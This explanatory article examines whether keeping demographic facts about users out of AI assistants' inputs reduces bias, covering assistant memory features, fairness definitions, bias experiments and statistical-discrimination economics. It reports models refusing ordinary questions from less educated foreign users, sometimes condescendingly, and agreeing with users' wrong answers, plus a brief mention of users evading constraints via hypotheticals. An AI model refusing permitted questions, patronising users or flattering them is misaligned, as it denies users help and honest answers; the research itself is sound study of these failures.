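# Withholding user information from AI assistants to reduce demographic bias

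## What an assistant knows about its user and how it can be kept from knowing

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a program that produces an answer by continuing the text it receives. That text now often includes facts about the user, such as a name, a job, an old conversation or a diagnosis from months ago. Companies supply these facts for personalisation, which means using information about a user to tailor answers to them. The same facts can lead the model to answer a woman, a Muslim or a pensioner according to what it has learned about women, Muslims or pensioners in general. One proposed remedy is withholding, which means keeping a fact about the user out of the text the model reads when it answers. Critics reply that an assistant with less information may rely more on group averages, and that the default answer it gives when it knows nothing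 about the user suits some people better than others.

The facts in dispute are mostly demographic attributes, meaning membership of a social group, such as sex, race, age, religion, disability or level of education. Demographic generalisation means answering an individual based on what one believes about a group that person belongs to. A shop assistant does this when they see that a customer is about seventy and fetch the phone with large buttons. Economists use the narrower term statistical discrimination for treating a person according to the group's average because the average is informative and finding out about the person takes money or effort. A car insurer does this when it charges a nineteen-year-old man more because young men crash more often. Even if the insurer has no dislike of young men and its figures are accurate, a careful nineteen-year-old pays more than his own risk warrants.

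Individuating information consists of facts about a particular person, such as skills, budget, tastes or history. For example, it would help a shop assistant serving a seventy-year-old customer to learn that she spent her career writing software. A proxy cue is a non-demographic detail that reveals a demographic attribute, as a first name usually reveals sex. Such cues can be enough to change how people are treated. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. The callback rate was 50% higher for applications with distinctively white names, such as Emily or Greg, than for those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha or Jamal.

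Most research on algorithmic fairness has dealt with people whom someone else is judging, such as job applicants. Eloundou and colleagues, who studied OpenAI's models, call fairness to such people third-person fairness and distinguish it from first-person fairness, which is fairness to the person using the chatbot. A chatbot is fair to Lakisha in the first-person sense if it helps her with her own résumé as well as it would have helped Emily. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

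### How facts about the user reach the model

Users often explain their circumstances in their messages to get a better answer. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, describes less visible ways an assistant gets information about its user. The software resends earlier messages in a conversation, whole or in summary, with each new one. Account settings can supply a name, a language and a location, and sometimes sex and date of birth. Custom instructions are text that the user writes once and the software attaches to every request. Saved memories are short notes that the system extracts from one conversation and keeps for later ones. The system can also search old chats, files or linked accounts such as email and retrieve passages close in meaning to the question. Users' wording may also reveal things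 they never meant to state, as may their accent and pitch when the model works from audio.

Nearly all of this ends up as extra text around the question. Simple code can add it. In a sample that Microsoft publishes for developers, a component runs before the model, looks up the stored user name and, if it finds one, adds personalisation instructions to the input. Google does the same thing on a far larger scale. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a list of restaurants near their hotel for a coming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the booking, then looks for past restaurant reservations to learn what the user likes, and may also draw on photos, Google searches and YouTube history. A user's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude more than the model can take in at once, so the system selects and condenses the parts that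 seem relevant to the request.

Suppose a user called Dorothy asks what to do with some savings. The text that reaches the model might run as follows (the case and the wording are invented, and products differ in the details):

> You are a helpful assistant. The user's name is Dorothy Hughes. General location: Leeds. Standing instructions from the user: keep answers short; I taught maths for thirty years. Saved memories: has type 2 diabetes; sings in the choir at St Mary's. From a chat in June: compared index funds; pension covers living costs. From connected email: Senior Railcard renewed in November. Current request: I've got £5,000 put by and won't need it for ten years. My husband says leave it in the bank. What should I do with it?

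This time Dorothy typed only the last three sentences. The passage doesn't state her sex, age or religion, but her name and husband suggest her sex, the railcard her age, and the choir her religion. It also includes the individuating facts that a financial adviser would want: ten years, a pension that covers her living costs, some knowledge of index funds, and comfort with numbers. Her diabetes is included too, though it has little to do with the question.

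Information about a user can also reach an assistant in two ways that leave no such line of text to inspect. In user modelling, as Sampson and Bogen describe it, a second AI system compresses a person's behaviour into a long string of numbers that accompanies the request. It can be hard to tell which characteristics the numbers capture, and an editor who can delete the choir from Dorothy's passage has no comparable way to delete her religion from the numbers. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, so the information is stored in the model itself. Companies mostly fine-tune for a profession or a type of customer, though Sampson and Bogen think it conceivable for a single account.

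### What the main assistants store in late 2026

The large companies have quite different rules for sensitive attributes, and Anthropic's are among the stricter ones. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory by default leaves out health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar topics, though users can opt in to storing them. Government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status stay out even if the user asks. Anthropic describes no equivalent exclusion for searching past chats, a separate feature with its own switch that is on by default for paying users who have it. Dorothy's diabetes would stay out of her saved memories by default, but it could still turn up if she asked Claude to find an old conversation that mentioned it.

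Microsoft states that Copilot, its consumer assistant, "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data" and that it filters sensitive content out of past conversations. The exception is Copilot Health, an optional feature that personalises answers using health information the user provides. But Copilot stores the user's name and interests, and if a setting called "Microsoft usage data" is on, Microsoft also draws on activity in its Bing search engine, MSN and the Edge browser. Names and browsing habits contain many proxy cues, so Copilot still has a good deal of information that points to a user's demographic attributes, even if it does not remember those attributes as stated facts.

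OpenAI and Google make weaker commitments. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and says ChatGPT may also use the account name. It warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Search Engine Journal had earlier reported that ChatGPT would not remember health details unless asked, but the current help page does not promise this. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, describes how a saved note that a user has depression and takes the antidepressant Lexapro can shape health conversations months later. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from users' chats to personalise answers. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, explains that linking Gmail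 or Google Photos is off by default and that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about matters such as health.

A Meta help page lists age and gender from the user's profile among the information that helps personalise conversations with Meta AI. Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses* reports that the company plans to add people's activity with other businesses, such as shopping, unless they switch that off.

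Most of these companies also offer a way to chat without memory, though what it leaves out varies more than the names suggest. ChatGPT's temporary chat has two versions, and the user must choose one before sending the first message. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the "Unpersonalized" version uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins, while the "Personalized" version can use all of them. Temporary chats originally never used memory, as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes, so users who learned the old rule could now be wrong about what the model reads. Even the unpersonalized version can use limited safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations.

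Claude's incognito chat skips memory, but Claude can still read the user's profile preferences, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. If Dorothy had written her thirty years of teaching into those preferences, the model would still see them. Google says that turning off personalisation for one Gemini chat shuts out past chats, standing instructions and connected apps, but not what the user has already typed in that chat. Google also always collects at least the user's general location. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports that Meta promises not to save these chats and that nobody, including Meta, can see them. This promise covers what happens to a chat afterwards, and a chat could meet it even if the model read a full profile of the user.

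### Forms of withholding

A fact can be missing from the model's input because nobody collected it, because the system stored it but did not retrieve it, or because something deleted it from the prompt (the assembled text) before the model ran. Never collecting a fact is the most secure option, since no stored copy can find its way back into the prompt. It is also the hardest to achieve retroactively, because the same fact can be stored in several places. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the saved memory that came from it, and OpenAI advises users to remove the memory, the original chat and any file or connected app that holds the same information. Google likewise tells Gemini users to delete the chats and disconnect the app, since doing only one leaves a copy that Gemini can still access.

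Telling a model to ignore a fact that it can still read does not count as withholding in this terminology. Gemini's aim of not making assumptions about health, for example, is a rule about behaviour, and the health information may still be in the text. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" is also closer to an instruction, since OpenAI explains that it reduces future references to the information but leaves the source in place. Sampson and Bogen add that developers may stop a chatbot from relying on a protected characteristic when it recommends jobs or housing, but that savvy users have got round such constraints by posing the question as a hypothetical or asking the chatbot to play a professional. Withholding is also easier to check. An auditor with access to the prompt can read it to confirm that a stated fact is absent, but has to run many requests and compare the answers to confirm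 that a model has obeyed an instruction to ignore the fact.

Users, developers and the businesses that deploy an assistant, for their staff or their customers, have different means at hand.

| | User | Developer | Deploying business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collected | Leaves the fact out of messages and profile | Bars a category from memory | Does not ask customers for it |
| Stored but not retrieved | Turns memory off, or opens an unpersonalised chat | Makes retrieval opt-in | Turns memory off for its staff |
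| Deleted from the prompt | Edits the message before sending it | Filters old chats before the model reads them | Strips fields from customer records |
| Told to ignore it (not withholding) | Writes a custom instruction | Trains or instructs the model | Adds its own standing instruction |

What users can control depends partly on the other two columns. In the workplace version of Copilot, administrators can turn memory off for individuals or the whole organisation, and Microsoft notes that staff cannot then turn it back on. Administrators also decide whether staff can open temporary chats in Gemini, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*. An employer can therefore remove a way of withholding information as well as provide one.

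### Two standards of fairness

Withholding a demographic attribute is an attempt at what computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, which requires that the attribute not be an input to the decision. An orchestra that auditions violinists behind a screen follows the same idea. The standard is easy to meet and verify, but it doesn't prevent the attribute from being inferred from other inputs. An audition would still count as unaware if the jury could guess a violinist's gender from the sound of high heels crossing the stage.

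Counterfactual fairness requires that the output would have been the same had the person's attribute been different. A letting agent meets this requirement if a caller would have been told the same things about a flat had she been of another race. For a chatbot, the requirement has to be statistical, because the same question can produce different answers on successive runs. Counterfactual fairness then holds if Y(a), the answer a given user would receive as a member of group a, has the same probability distribution as Y(b), the answer that same user would receive as a member of group b.

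Taken strictly, the condition is demanding. If Dorothy had been a man, the name would have been different, and perhaps the phrasing and choice of question too, and the comparison has to include all of these differences. The usual counterfactual test keeps the request the same and changes only the user's apparent group, typically by swapping the name. Eloundou and colleagues, who use this test, acknowledge that it misses biases tied to how different groups write and what they ask about. If the prompt contained neither the attribute nor any trace of it, the model would receive identical text in both cases, so the two distributions of answers would have to match. Deleting Dorothy's date of birth while leaving in her Senior Railcard achieves unawareness of her age, but does not guarantee that her age won't affect the answer.

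## The case for withholding

Withholding can achieve counterfactual fairness because a model that reads identical text for two users gives both the same distribution of answers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this distribution as f(q | c), where q is the question and c is the context about the user. That context consists of a demographic attribute and everything else, r. When the text includes the attribute, a woman's answer comes from f(q | r, woman), and the answer for an otherwise identical man comes from f(q | r, man). These distributions can differ. Without the attribute, both users' answers come from f(q | r).

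This result covers tone, length, mistakes and refusals as well as the advice itself, and it holds however biased the model is. Developers have to find a bias before they can train it out of a model, whereas deletion also works against stereotypes nobody has noticed. Deletion can help even when it only partly succeeds. If, for 90 in every 100 users, the remaining text would be the same whichever group they belonged to, the attribute could affect only the other ten users' answers. But the result doesn't guarantee good answers, since two users can get equally poor advice.

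The case for withholding an attribute rests on three premises:

1. Answers shift with the attribute. If they don't, there is no bias to remove.
2. The question does not justify the shift. Pregnancy, for example, should change an answer about which painkiller to take.
3. No proxy cue remains in the text. Even the subjects a person talks about might be enough, a possibility that *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines.

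Answers will be equal if there are no proxy cues. The other two premises determine whether equal answers are worth having. *Necessary for What?* (2026) gives some reason to think that a model often loses little without demographic attributes. In its experiment, language models predicted how individual survey respondents would answer, and once a model had seen eight of a person's answers, the person's demographics added little. But predicting survey answers is different from giving advice, and demographics did help the models reproduce differences between groups. In one American panel, adding demographics raised the share of those differences that the typical model reproduced from 23% to 42%.

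Most of the experiments concern the more basic question of whether answers shift at all.

### Advice after an autism disclosure

Some autistic people tell an assistant about their autism in the hope of getting better advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this disclosure in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* For each of 12 documented stereotypes of autistic people, such as introverted, obsessive, dangerous and honest, they wrote a dilemma in the form "Should I do A or B?" In the introversion dilemma, the user is drained after a long day and colleagues have invited them out for drinks. Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, for a total of 120 per stereotype. The same models then answered every variation ten times under each of four conditions, giving about 345,000 responses.

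The user disclosed autism in one condition and nothing in another. In the remaining two, the user claimed either the stereotyped trait or its opposite, for example "introverted" or "extroverted". These two conditions tested whether the dilemmas could reveal stereotyping. If a model gives introverts and extroverts the same advice about the drinks, its answers can't show whether it treats autistic people as introverts. The trait changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, so most of the dilemmas passed this test.

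Disclosing autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, mostly towards caution. The table gives the percentage of responses that recommended the more cautious option, first without and then with the disclosure.

| Model | Decline the invitation | Stick with a favourite | Stay home from a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 → 74 | 64 → 95 | 29 → 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 → 77 | 59 → 94 | 29 → 46 |
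| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16 → 74 | 62 → 93 | 39 → 57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 → 84 | 24 → 79 | 49 → 69 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 44 → 75 | 23 → 60 | 33 → 40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34 → 61 | 20 → 73 | 24 → 30 |

These effects are large for a single sentence about the user, although disclosure made little difference in the dilemmas about intelligence, honesty and meanness. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several were the cheaper versions in their families. Wohn and colleagues also made the models choose between two options, which real users rarely ask them to do.

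It is less clear that the models were applying the stereotypes. Wohn and colleagues checked whether disclosing autism shifted the advice most in the same dilemmas where disclosing the stereotyped trait did. The match was fairly good for obsessiveness in Gemini (a correlation of 0.60) and introversion in Claude (0.55), but the average across all the stereotypes ranged from 0.01 in Qwen to 0.33 in DeepSeek. Sometimes the two effects ran in opposite directions. For example, DeepSeek was more likely to recommend confronting a rude stranger when users described themselves as dangerous or intimidating, and less likely when they said they were autistic. Wohn and colleagues suspect that the models also treat autism as a medical problem that calls for caution, or tell autistic users what such users supposedly want to hear. Deleting the disclosure would remove the shift whichever explanation is right.

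They had designed the dilemmas so that either option could be reasonable, which means a shift towards caution isn't necessarily a mistake. The 11 autistic adults they interviewed disagreed about the cautious advice. One appreciated it and didn't want an assistant to push them into something that would lead to burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, while a third thought the same advice made some sense. A fourth said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some found the changes helpful in one example and patronising in another.

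Several of them assumed bias when they saw charts of how often the advice changed, then softened that judgment when they read a model's explanation, which might mention the user's comfort. A real user sees only the explanation, so they could easily accept a recommendation without learning that the model would have given most other people the opposite advice.

Only one of the 11 said they would not tell an assistant about their autism, but several preferred to describe specific traits or needs instead of giving the label. Users who do this share information about themselves as individuals without naming their group, which is close to what defenders of withholding want.

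### Questions with one right answer

With exam questions, there is no need to decide whether a shift is justified, because the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) used 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about topics such as common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of an invented user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and a control run had no biography. The models tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all date from early 2024.

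Claude 3 Opus showed the clearest pattern. It answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when given no user biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian user, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. It also refused about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with under 4% when given no biography. Some of these refusals were on topics, such as nuclear power and anatomy, that it discussed with other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 44% of those to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. A few imitated broken English.

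Results for the other two models were more mixed. GPT-4 never lost more than about three percentage points on the science questions. Llama 3's score fell from 89% to 67% for a highly educated American in one set of biographies, but it scored about 90% for highly educated Americans in another set. Education and nationality can't explain that difference, so other details in the biographies must also have mattered.

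Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Personalization Trap*, compared 15 models with and without a remembered user profile on a standard test of emotional understanding, in which the test-taker works out what people feel in short scenarios. Nine people first reviewed the 42 questions, and the team dropped nine questions because at least a fifth of the reviewers thought the answer might reasonably vary with a person's background. If adding a profile changes a model's answers to the remaining 33 questions, that change is hard to defend as useful personalisation.

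Each profile came in an advantaged and a disadvantaged version, such as a full professor at Stanford and an adjunct at a regional university. Fang and colleagues report that memory significantly changed the scores of 11 models, usually lowering them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% with no profile to 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.9% to 81.6% and 76.6%, respectively. A few models improved, including GPT-OSS 20B, which gained about six points with either kind of profile.

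Adding any profile lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score about four times as much as changing an advantaged profile into a disadvantaged one. Most of the drop seems to have come from irrelevant personal detail, so deleting only the demographic attributes might not have restored the score.

A second experiment tested demographic details alone, using 81 profiles that combined three categories each of gender, age, religion and ethnicity. Several models were less accurate for users who were Muslim, non-binary or over 65, but the direction of the bias depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim ones, while Qwen3 4B did much better for Muslim users. A correction designed for one model could therefore make another worse. Withholding avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the direction of the bias.

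Newer models may lose less on plain factual questions. PRISK, an evaluation published by Wang and colleagues in August 2026, covers 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compares answers given without user context to answers given with a profile, retrieved memories, or both. Adding a profile to questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge lowered accuracy by at most 4.3% across three of the smaller models, far less than Claude 3 Opus lost for its less educated Iranian user. But these figures are averages over a wide mix of users and could hide a bigger loss for one group.

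Recent models more often brought up personal details that had nothing to do with the question. A widowed, retired police officer asked Claude Haiku 4.5 how GDP differs from GNP, and got a correct definition followed by a comparison with crime statistics. Such remarks are irritating, but the user can see them. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary references to the user's profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 100 to 26.5 when it had the profile, while GPT-5.4's fell only to 86.3.

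### Advice about money

Missing options are harder to notice. For open-ended questions such as how to earn extra income, Wang and colleagues pooled all the suggestions a model gave different users. They then had a language model mark which suggestions would be useful to each user and measured what share of these the assistant offered. GPT-5.4 offered 87% of the useful options without a profile and 34% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 86% and 40%. Human raters still scored the answers similarly for usefulness, with an average across the models of 4.6 out of 5 without a profile and 4.5 with one. The missing options may not have mattered much, or people who read a single answer may be unable to judge what it has left out.

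For the question about extra income, the omissions followed familiar stereotypes. Models steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards crafts and freelance photography. Users in poor health were less likely to be told about consulting. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one question with 42 possible options, and with that many options some differences would look significant by chance.

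The rest of PRISK is weaker evidence about the effect of demographic attributes, because its profiles also contain emotional states and stated preferences. For example, models with a profile became much more likely to agree with the user's opinions. But when Wang and colleagues reversed the stated preference, about 95% of the responses reversed too, so deleting the user's age or sex would not prevent this agreement.

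Salary advice provides cleaner evidence, because the prompts changed only the attribute. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts in which a user asked what salary to request as an opening offer for a junior or senior job in Denver, in one of five fields. The user stated a sex, an ethnicity or a status such as expatriate or refugee. Four models released in 2024 answered each version 30 times. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between groups, or 27.8%. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees often got lower figures than expatriates. The paper also combined the attributes with the highest and lowest averages into two profiles. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

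In the same paper, Sorokovikova and colleagues told the model that it was itself a woman or a refugee, then gave it a multiple-choice knowledge test. Only 5 of 720 comparisons differed significantly, but this result has little bearing on how models treat users because the demographic details described the model. When a user stated their sex and asked whether their answer to such a question was right, several models agreed with women more often than with men, even when the answer was wrong.

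### Deleting an attribute or asking the model to ignore it

Telling a model to disregard irrelevant attributes may not stop them from distorting its answers. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this in PRISK by having the model reason, before answering, about whether the profile and memories were necessary for the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped mentioning the profile, and its score on avoiding superfluous remarks rose from 15.6 to 91.0. But its suggestions stayed narrow. The share of useful options it offered rose only from 31% to 39%, compared with 83% when it had no information about the user.

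This may be the best evidence for withholding user information rather than instructing the model how to use it. It suggests that a profile can influence an answer even after the model has considered whether the profile is relevant. A user who sees no mention of their background might then wrongly conclude that it played no part. The comparison is limited, however, because the profiles included preferences, some of which might be legitimate reasons to narrow a list of suggestions.

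Developers could also train models to disregard irrelevant user information. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples, rewarding correct answers in which the model identified the user's profile as irrelevant. In Qwen3 1.7B, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. In Gemma 2 2B, advantaged users went from a 5.5-point lead to a 2.3-point deficit. Both models also became slightly worse at following instructions. Larger models and training sets could produce better results, but developers would have to repeat the measurement for every group and every new model.

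The closest thing to a direct test of deletion comes from recruitment, where the people at risk are the candidates rather than the user. *From Personalization to Prejudice* (Gharat, Agrawal and Patro, 2026) studies a GPT-4.1 agent that searches for and ranks job candidates, using a memory of whom each recruiter shortlisted before. The paper estimates the share of a reader's attention that men would get in the final list, giving more weight to higher positions. That share was 68% when the recruiter's past choices leaned towards men and 30% when they leaned towards women, which shows that the agent applied the recruiter's habits to new candidates.

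Gharat and colleagues then removed explicit indications of gender from the recruiter's memory and from the candidates' biographies. The figures moved to 56% and 40%, which cut the gap by more than half, from 38 percentage points to 16, even though words that hint at gender, such as "actress" and "husband", remained. The result is encouraging for withholding, but a recruiter's record of past choices is very different from a user's own profile, so withholding user information may not reduce bias by the same fraction.

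### When the generalisation is accurate

Even if the lower salary suggestions for women reflected real pay data, a woman who followed them would ask for less than a man with the same record, and her salary would help keep the average for women low. Someone might still call the suggestions realistic, so defenders of withholding need a moral argument as well as a statistical one. They have to show that judging a person by their group can wrong that person even when the generalisation is true.

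In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), the philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it is true. She considers someone who infers from a diner's race that he will tip badly. Basu holds that this belief can wrong the diner even if he does tip badly, because people care about what others believe of them as well as how others act towards them.

Whether language models have beliefs is controversial, so an argument about treatment may suit assistants better. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and respecting their ability to make their own choices. On this view, there is something wrong with the advice about the drinks. The user has described the evening and their reasons for and against going, yet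 adding one word about a group raises how often Claude 3.5 Haiku recommends staying home from 16% to 74%. One of the autistic interviewees similarly complained that the advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

Memory makes this objection more serious. A shop assistant's wrong assumption about a customer affects one purchase, but an AI assistant that remembers a user's diagnosis can apply one wrong assumption to questions about work, friends and holidays for years. Each piece of advice might look sensible on its own.

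The main reply is that nobody can avoid generalising about people. Frederick Schauer, another legal scholar, argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even evidence that looks individual depends on generalisations. For instance, an assistant can learn something about Dorothy from her thirty years of teaching maths only because maths teachers tend to be comfortable with numbers. If relying on any generalisation were wrong, her career would have to be withheld along with her age and sex, and the assistant would have almost no information about her to use.

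The philosopher Erin Beeghly also doubts that one principle can separate acceptable from unacceptable stereotyping. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), she rejects as a general theory the idea that stereotyping is wrong exactly when it fails to treat someone as an individual. A doctor who asks an eighty-year-old patient about falls relies on a group average, but few patients would feel wronged.

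This reply refutes the claim that every demographic generalisation wrongs someone, but not a narrower objection to generalisations that outweigh what a person has said about themselves or add to a disadvantage their group already has. That objection is a good reason to withhold a user's sex when they ask about salary, but a much weaker reason to withhold their age when they ask about falls. It is also weaker when the user volunteers the attribute for the question they are asking. Wohn and colleagues point out that people who disclose their autism usually expect it to affect the answer, so ignoring it completely could seem dismissive.

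## The case for telling the assistant more

Critics of withholding also want assistants to treat people as individuals, but they argue that this requires knowing something about each person. If Dorothy asks about her £5,000 and the assistant knows only her name and that she has a railcard, it can tailor its answer only to older women in general. Once it also knows that she taught maths for thirty years and has compared index funds, her age and sex add much less useful information. On this view, withholding the wrong facts makes the assistant generalise more from demographics.

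In 1990, the psychologists Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg described human judgment in similar terms. They proposed that people first judge someone by the category that person seems to belong to, then rely more on the person's own attributes if they have enough information and motivation. Economists had already expressed much the same idea as a formula, which shows how much individual detail is enough and what is lost by hiding the group instead.

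### How much the group counts

The standard model comes from Edmund Phelps's *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set it out in detail. An employer wants to know a worker's true skill but sees only a test score, which is the true skill plus random error. The employer's best estimate is a weighted average:

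estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × individual signal

The weight r is the signal's reliability, which equals the variance of true skill within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. It ranges from 0, for a worthless test that leaves the employer with only the group mean, to 1, for a perfect test that lets the employer ignore the group.

The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that has to judge how much financial detail a user can follow. In an invented example, users over age 70 average 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and younger users average 60. The variance within each group is 100, so about two-thirds of people fall within ten points of their group's average. An older user and a younger user each write something that suggests a score of 70.

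If each of them made only a passing remark, the error variance might be 300. Then r is 100 / (100 + 300), or 0.25, and the assistant's estimates are 47.5 for the older user and 62.5 for the younger one. If each had discussed index funds at length, the error variance might be 25, which makes r 0.8 and the estimates 64 and 68. The gap between two users who send the same signal is always (1 − r) times the difference between the group means, so it shrinks from 20 points with no signal to 15 with the remark and 4 with the discussion.

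Hiding the users' ages removes the gap. If the two groups are the same size, the assistant now faces a single population with a mean of 50 and a variance of 200, because the difference between the groups now counts as variation among people. The best linear estimate for both users is about 58 after the remark and 68 after the discussion. In the table comparing the options, "typical error" is the square root of the average squared error over everyone in a group, and it is the same for both groups in this example.

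| What the assistant knows | Older user | Younger user | Gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group only | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10.0 |
| Age group and a remark | 47.5 | 62.5 | 15 | 8.7 |
| Age group and a discussion | 64 | 68 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 |
| A remark only | 58 | 58 | 0 | 11.0 |
| A discussion only | 68 | 68 | 0 | 4.7 |

When the assistant has only a remark to go on, hiding the user's age raises the typical error from 8.7 points to 11.0. With age hidden, the estimates are on average 6 points too high for older users and 6 points too low for younger ones, so older users would get more jargon than they can follow and younger users more explanation than they need. After a long discussion, hiding age raises the typical error by only 0.2 points, and the average overestimate for older users and underestimate for younger ones fall to about 1 point.

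These averages don't show that withholding information helps some users in a group and hurts others. An older user whose true score is 70 does better when the assistant doesn't know her age, because an estimate of 58 is closer to 70 than 47.5 is. Older users who are typical of their group do worse when it doesn't know their age. Someone who mainly wants to protect people from stereotypes that don't fit them will therefore read the table differently from someone who wants the fewest mistakes overall.

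Critics can use the formula to argue strongly against removing individual facts along with demographic ones, which is roughly what happens when a user turns memory off. The assistant would no longer know about Dorothy's teaching career or her research into index funds, but her message would still mention her husband. This would move her towards the top row of the table. The formula is a much weaker argument against hiding only the group, because knowing the group adds almost nothing when the assistant has good individual information.

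Phelps's model also assumes that employers know the true group means. Aigner and Cain defend this assumption by arguing that employers who persistently misjudge workers lose out to competitors. There is less reason to expect a language model's averages to be right, because it learns them from text and users rarely find out when it has misjudged them. If the assistant's estimate of the difference between the age groups were wrongly 40 points, every gap in the table would double. Reliable detail would still remove 80% of the gap, so information about the individual can help against false stereotypes as well as true ones.

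Reliability can also differ between groups. Aigner and Cain note that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Suppose two groups both average 50, but an assistant interprets one group's writing style well (r = 0.8) and the other's badly (r = 0.25). Two users who each send a signal of 70 would get estimates of 66 and 55, even though the assistant holds no stereotype about either group's average. Telling this assistant more would help only if it could interpret the extra information.

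Aigner and Cain doubted that models of this kind explain most discrimination in the labour market. If two groups have the same average ability and employers estimate it without bias, overpayments and underpayments cancel out and the groups earn the same on average. But a capable worker is still underpaid if her pay reflects her group's average, and field experiments have since shown that employers sometimes rely on group membership when they can no longer see a fact about the individual.

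### What employers did with less information

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Supporters hoped these laws would especially help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. They varied whether each applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction.

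Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Before laws banned the question, white applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, the difference was 43%. Agan and Starr think employers most likely guessed from applicants' race who had a record, and overestimated the real racial difference in conviction rates.

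According to their research brief for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, white men with records received many more callbacks, while Black men without records received far fewer because they could no longer show employers that they had no record. The racial gap didn't grow significantly at companies that had never asked about records, so something else happening at the time is unlikely to have caused the change.

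The experiment measured callbacks, and it is less clear that the laws changed who got jobs. In *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen found that such laws reduced employment among young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected mistakes in how the laws were coded and re-examined that finding. The decline remained in one national survey, but a second, much larger survey no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

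Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the study period to 2019 and found no consistent effect on the employment of men without a college degree. Where the laws applied, employment among young Black men fell by three to four points between 2004 and 2014, then rose by two points between 2014 and 2019. Kaestner and Wang suspect the earlier fall was spurious, because it came largely from an implausibly strong association with laws that covered only state government jobs.

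None of this refutes the callback experiment, which looked at employers that actually removed the question. Kaestner and Wang note that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers are willing to hire people with records anyway, so a real change at some companies might not show up in national employment figures. There is similar evidence on credit checks and drug tests. According to EconoFact, a site that summarises economic research, bans on checking applicants' credit histories reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 7–16%, while allowing employers to test employees for drugs raised employment among low-skilled Black men by 7–30%.

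However, a criminal record is a fact about an individual, and these employers could still see a name that suggested race. Ban the box therefore shows the danger of hiding information about individuals while leaving a demographic proxy visible. It provides little evidence about what happens when the demographic attribute itself is hidden.

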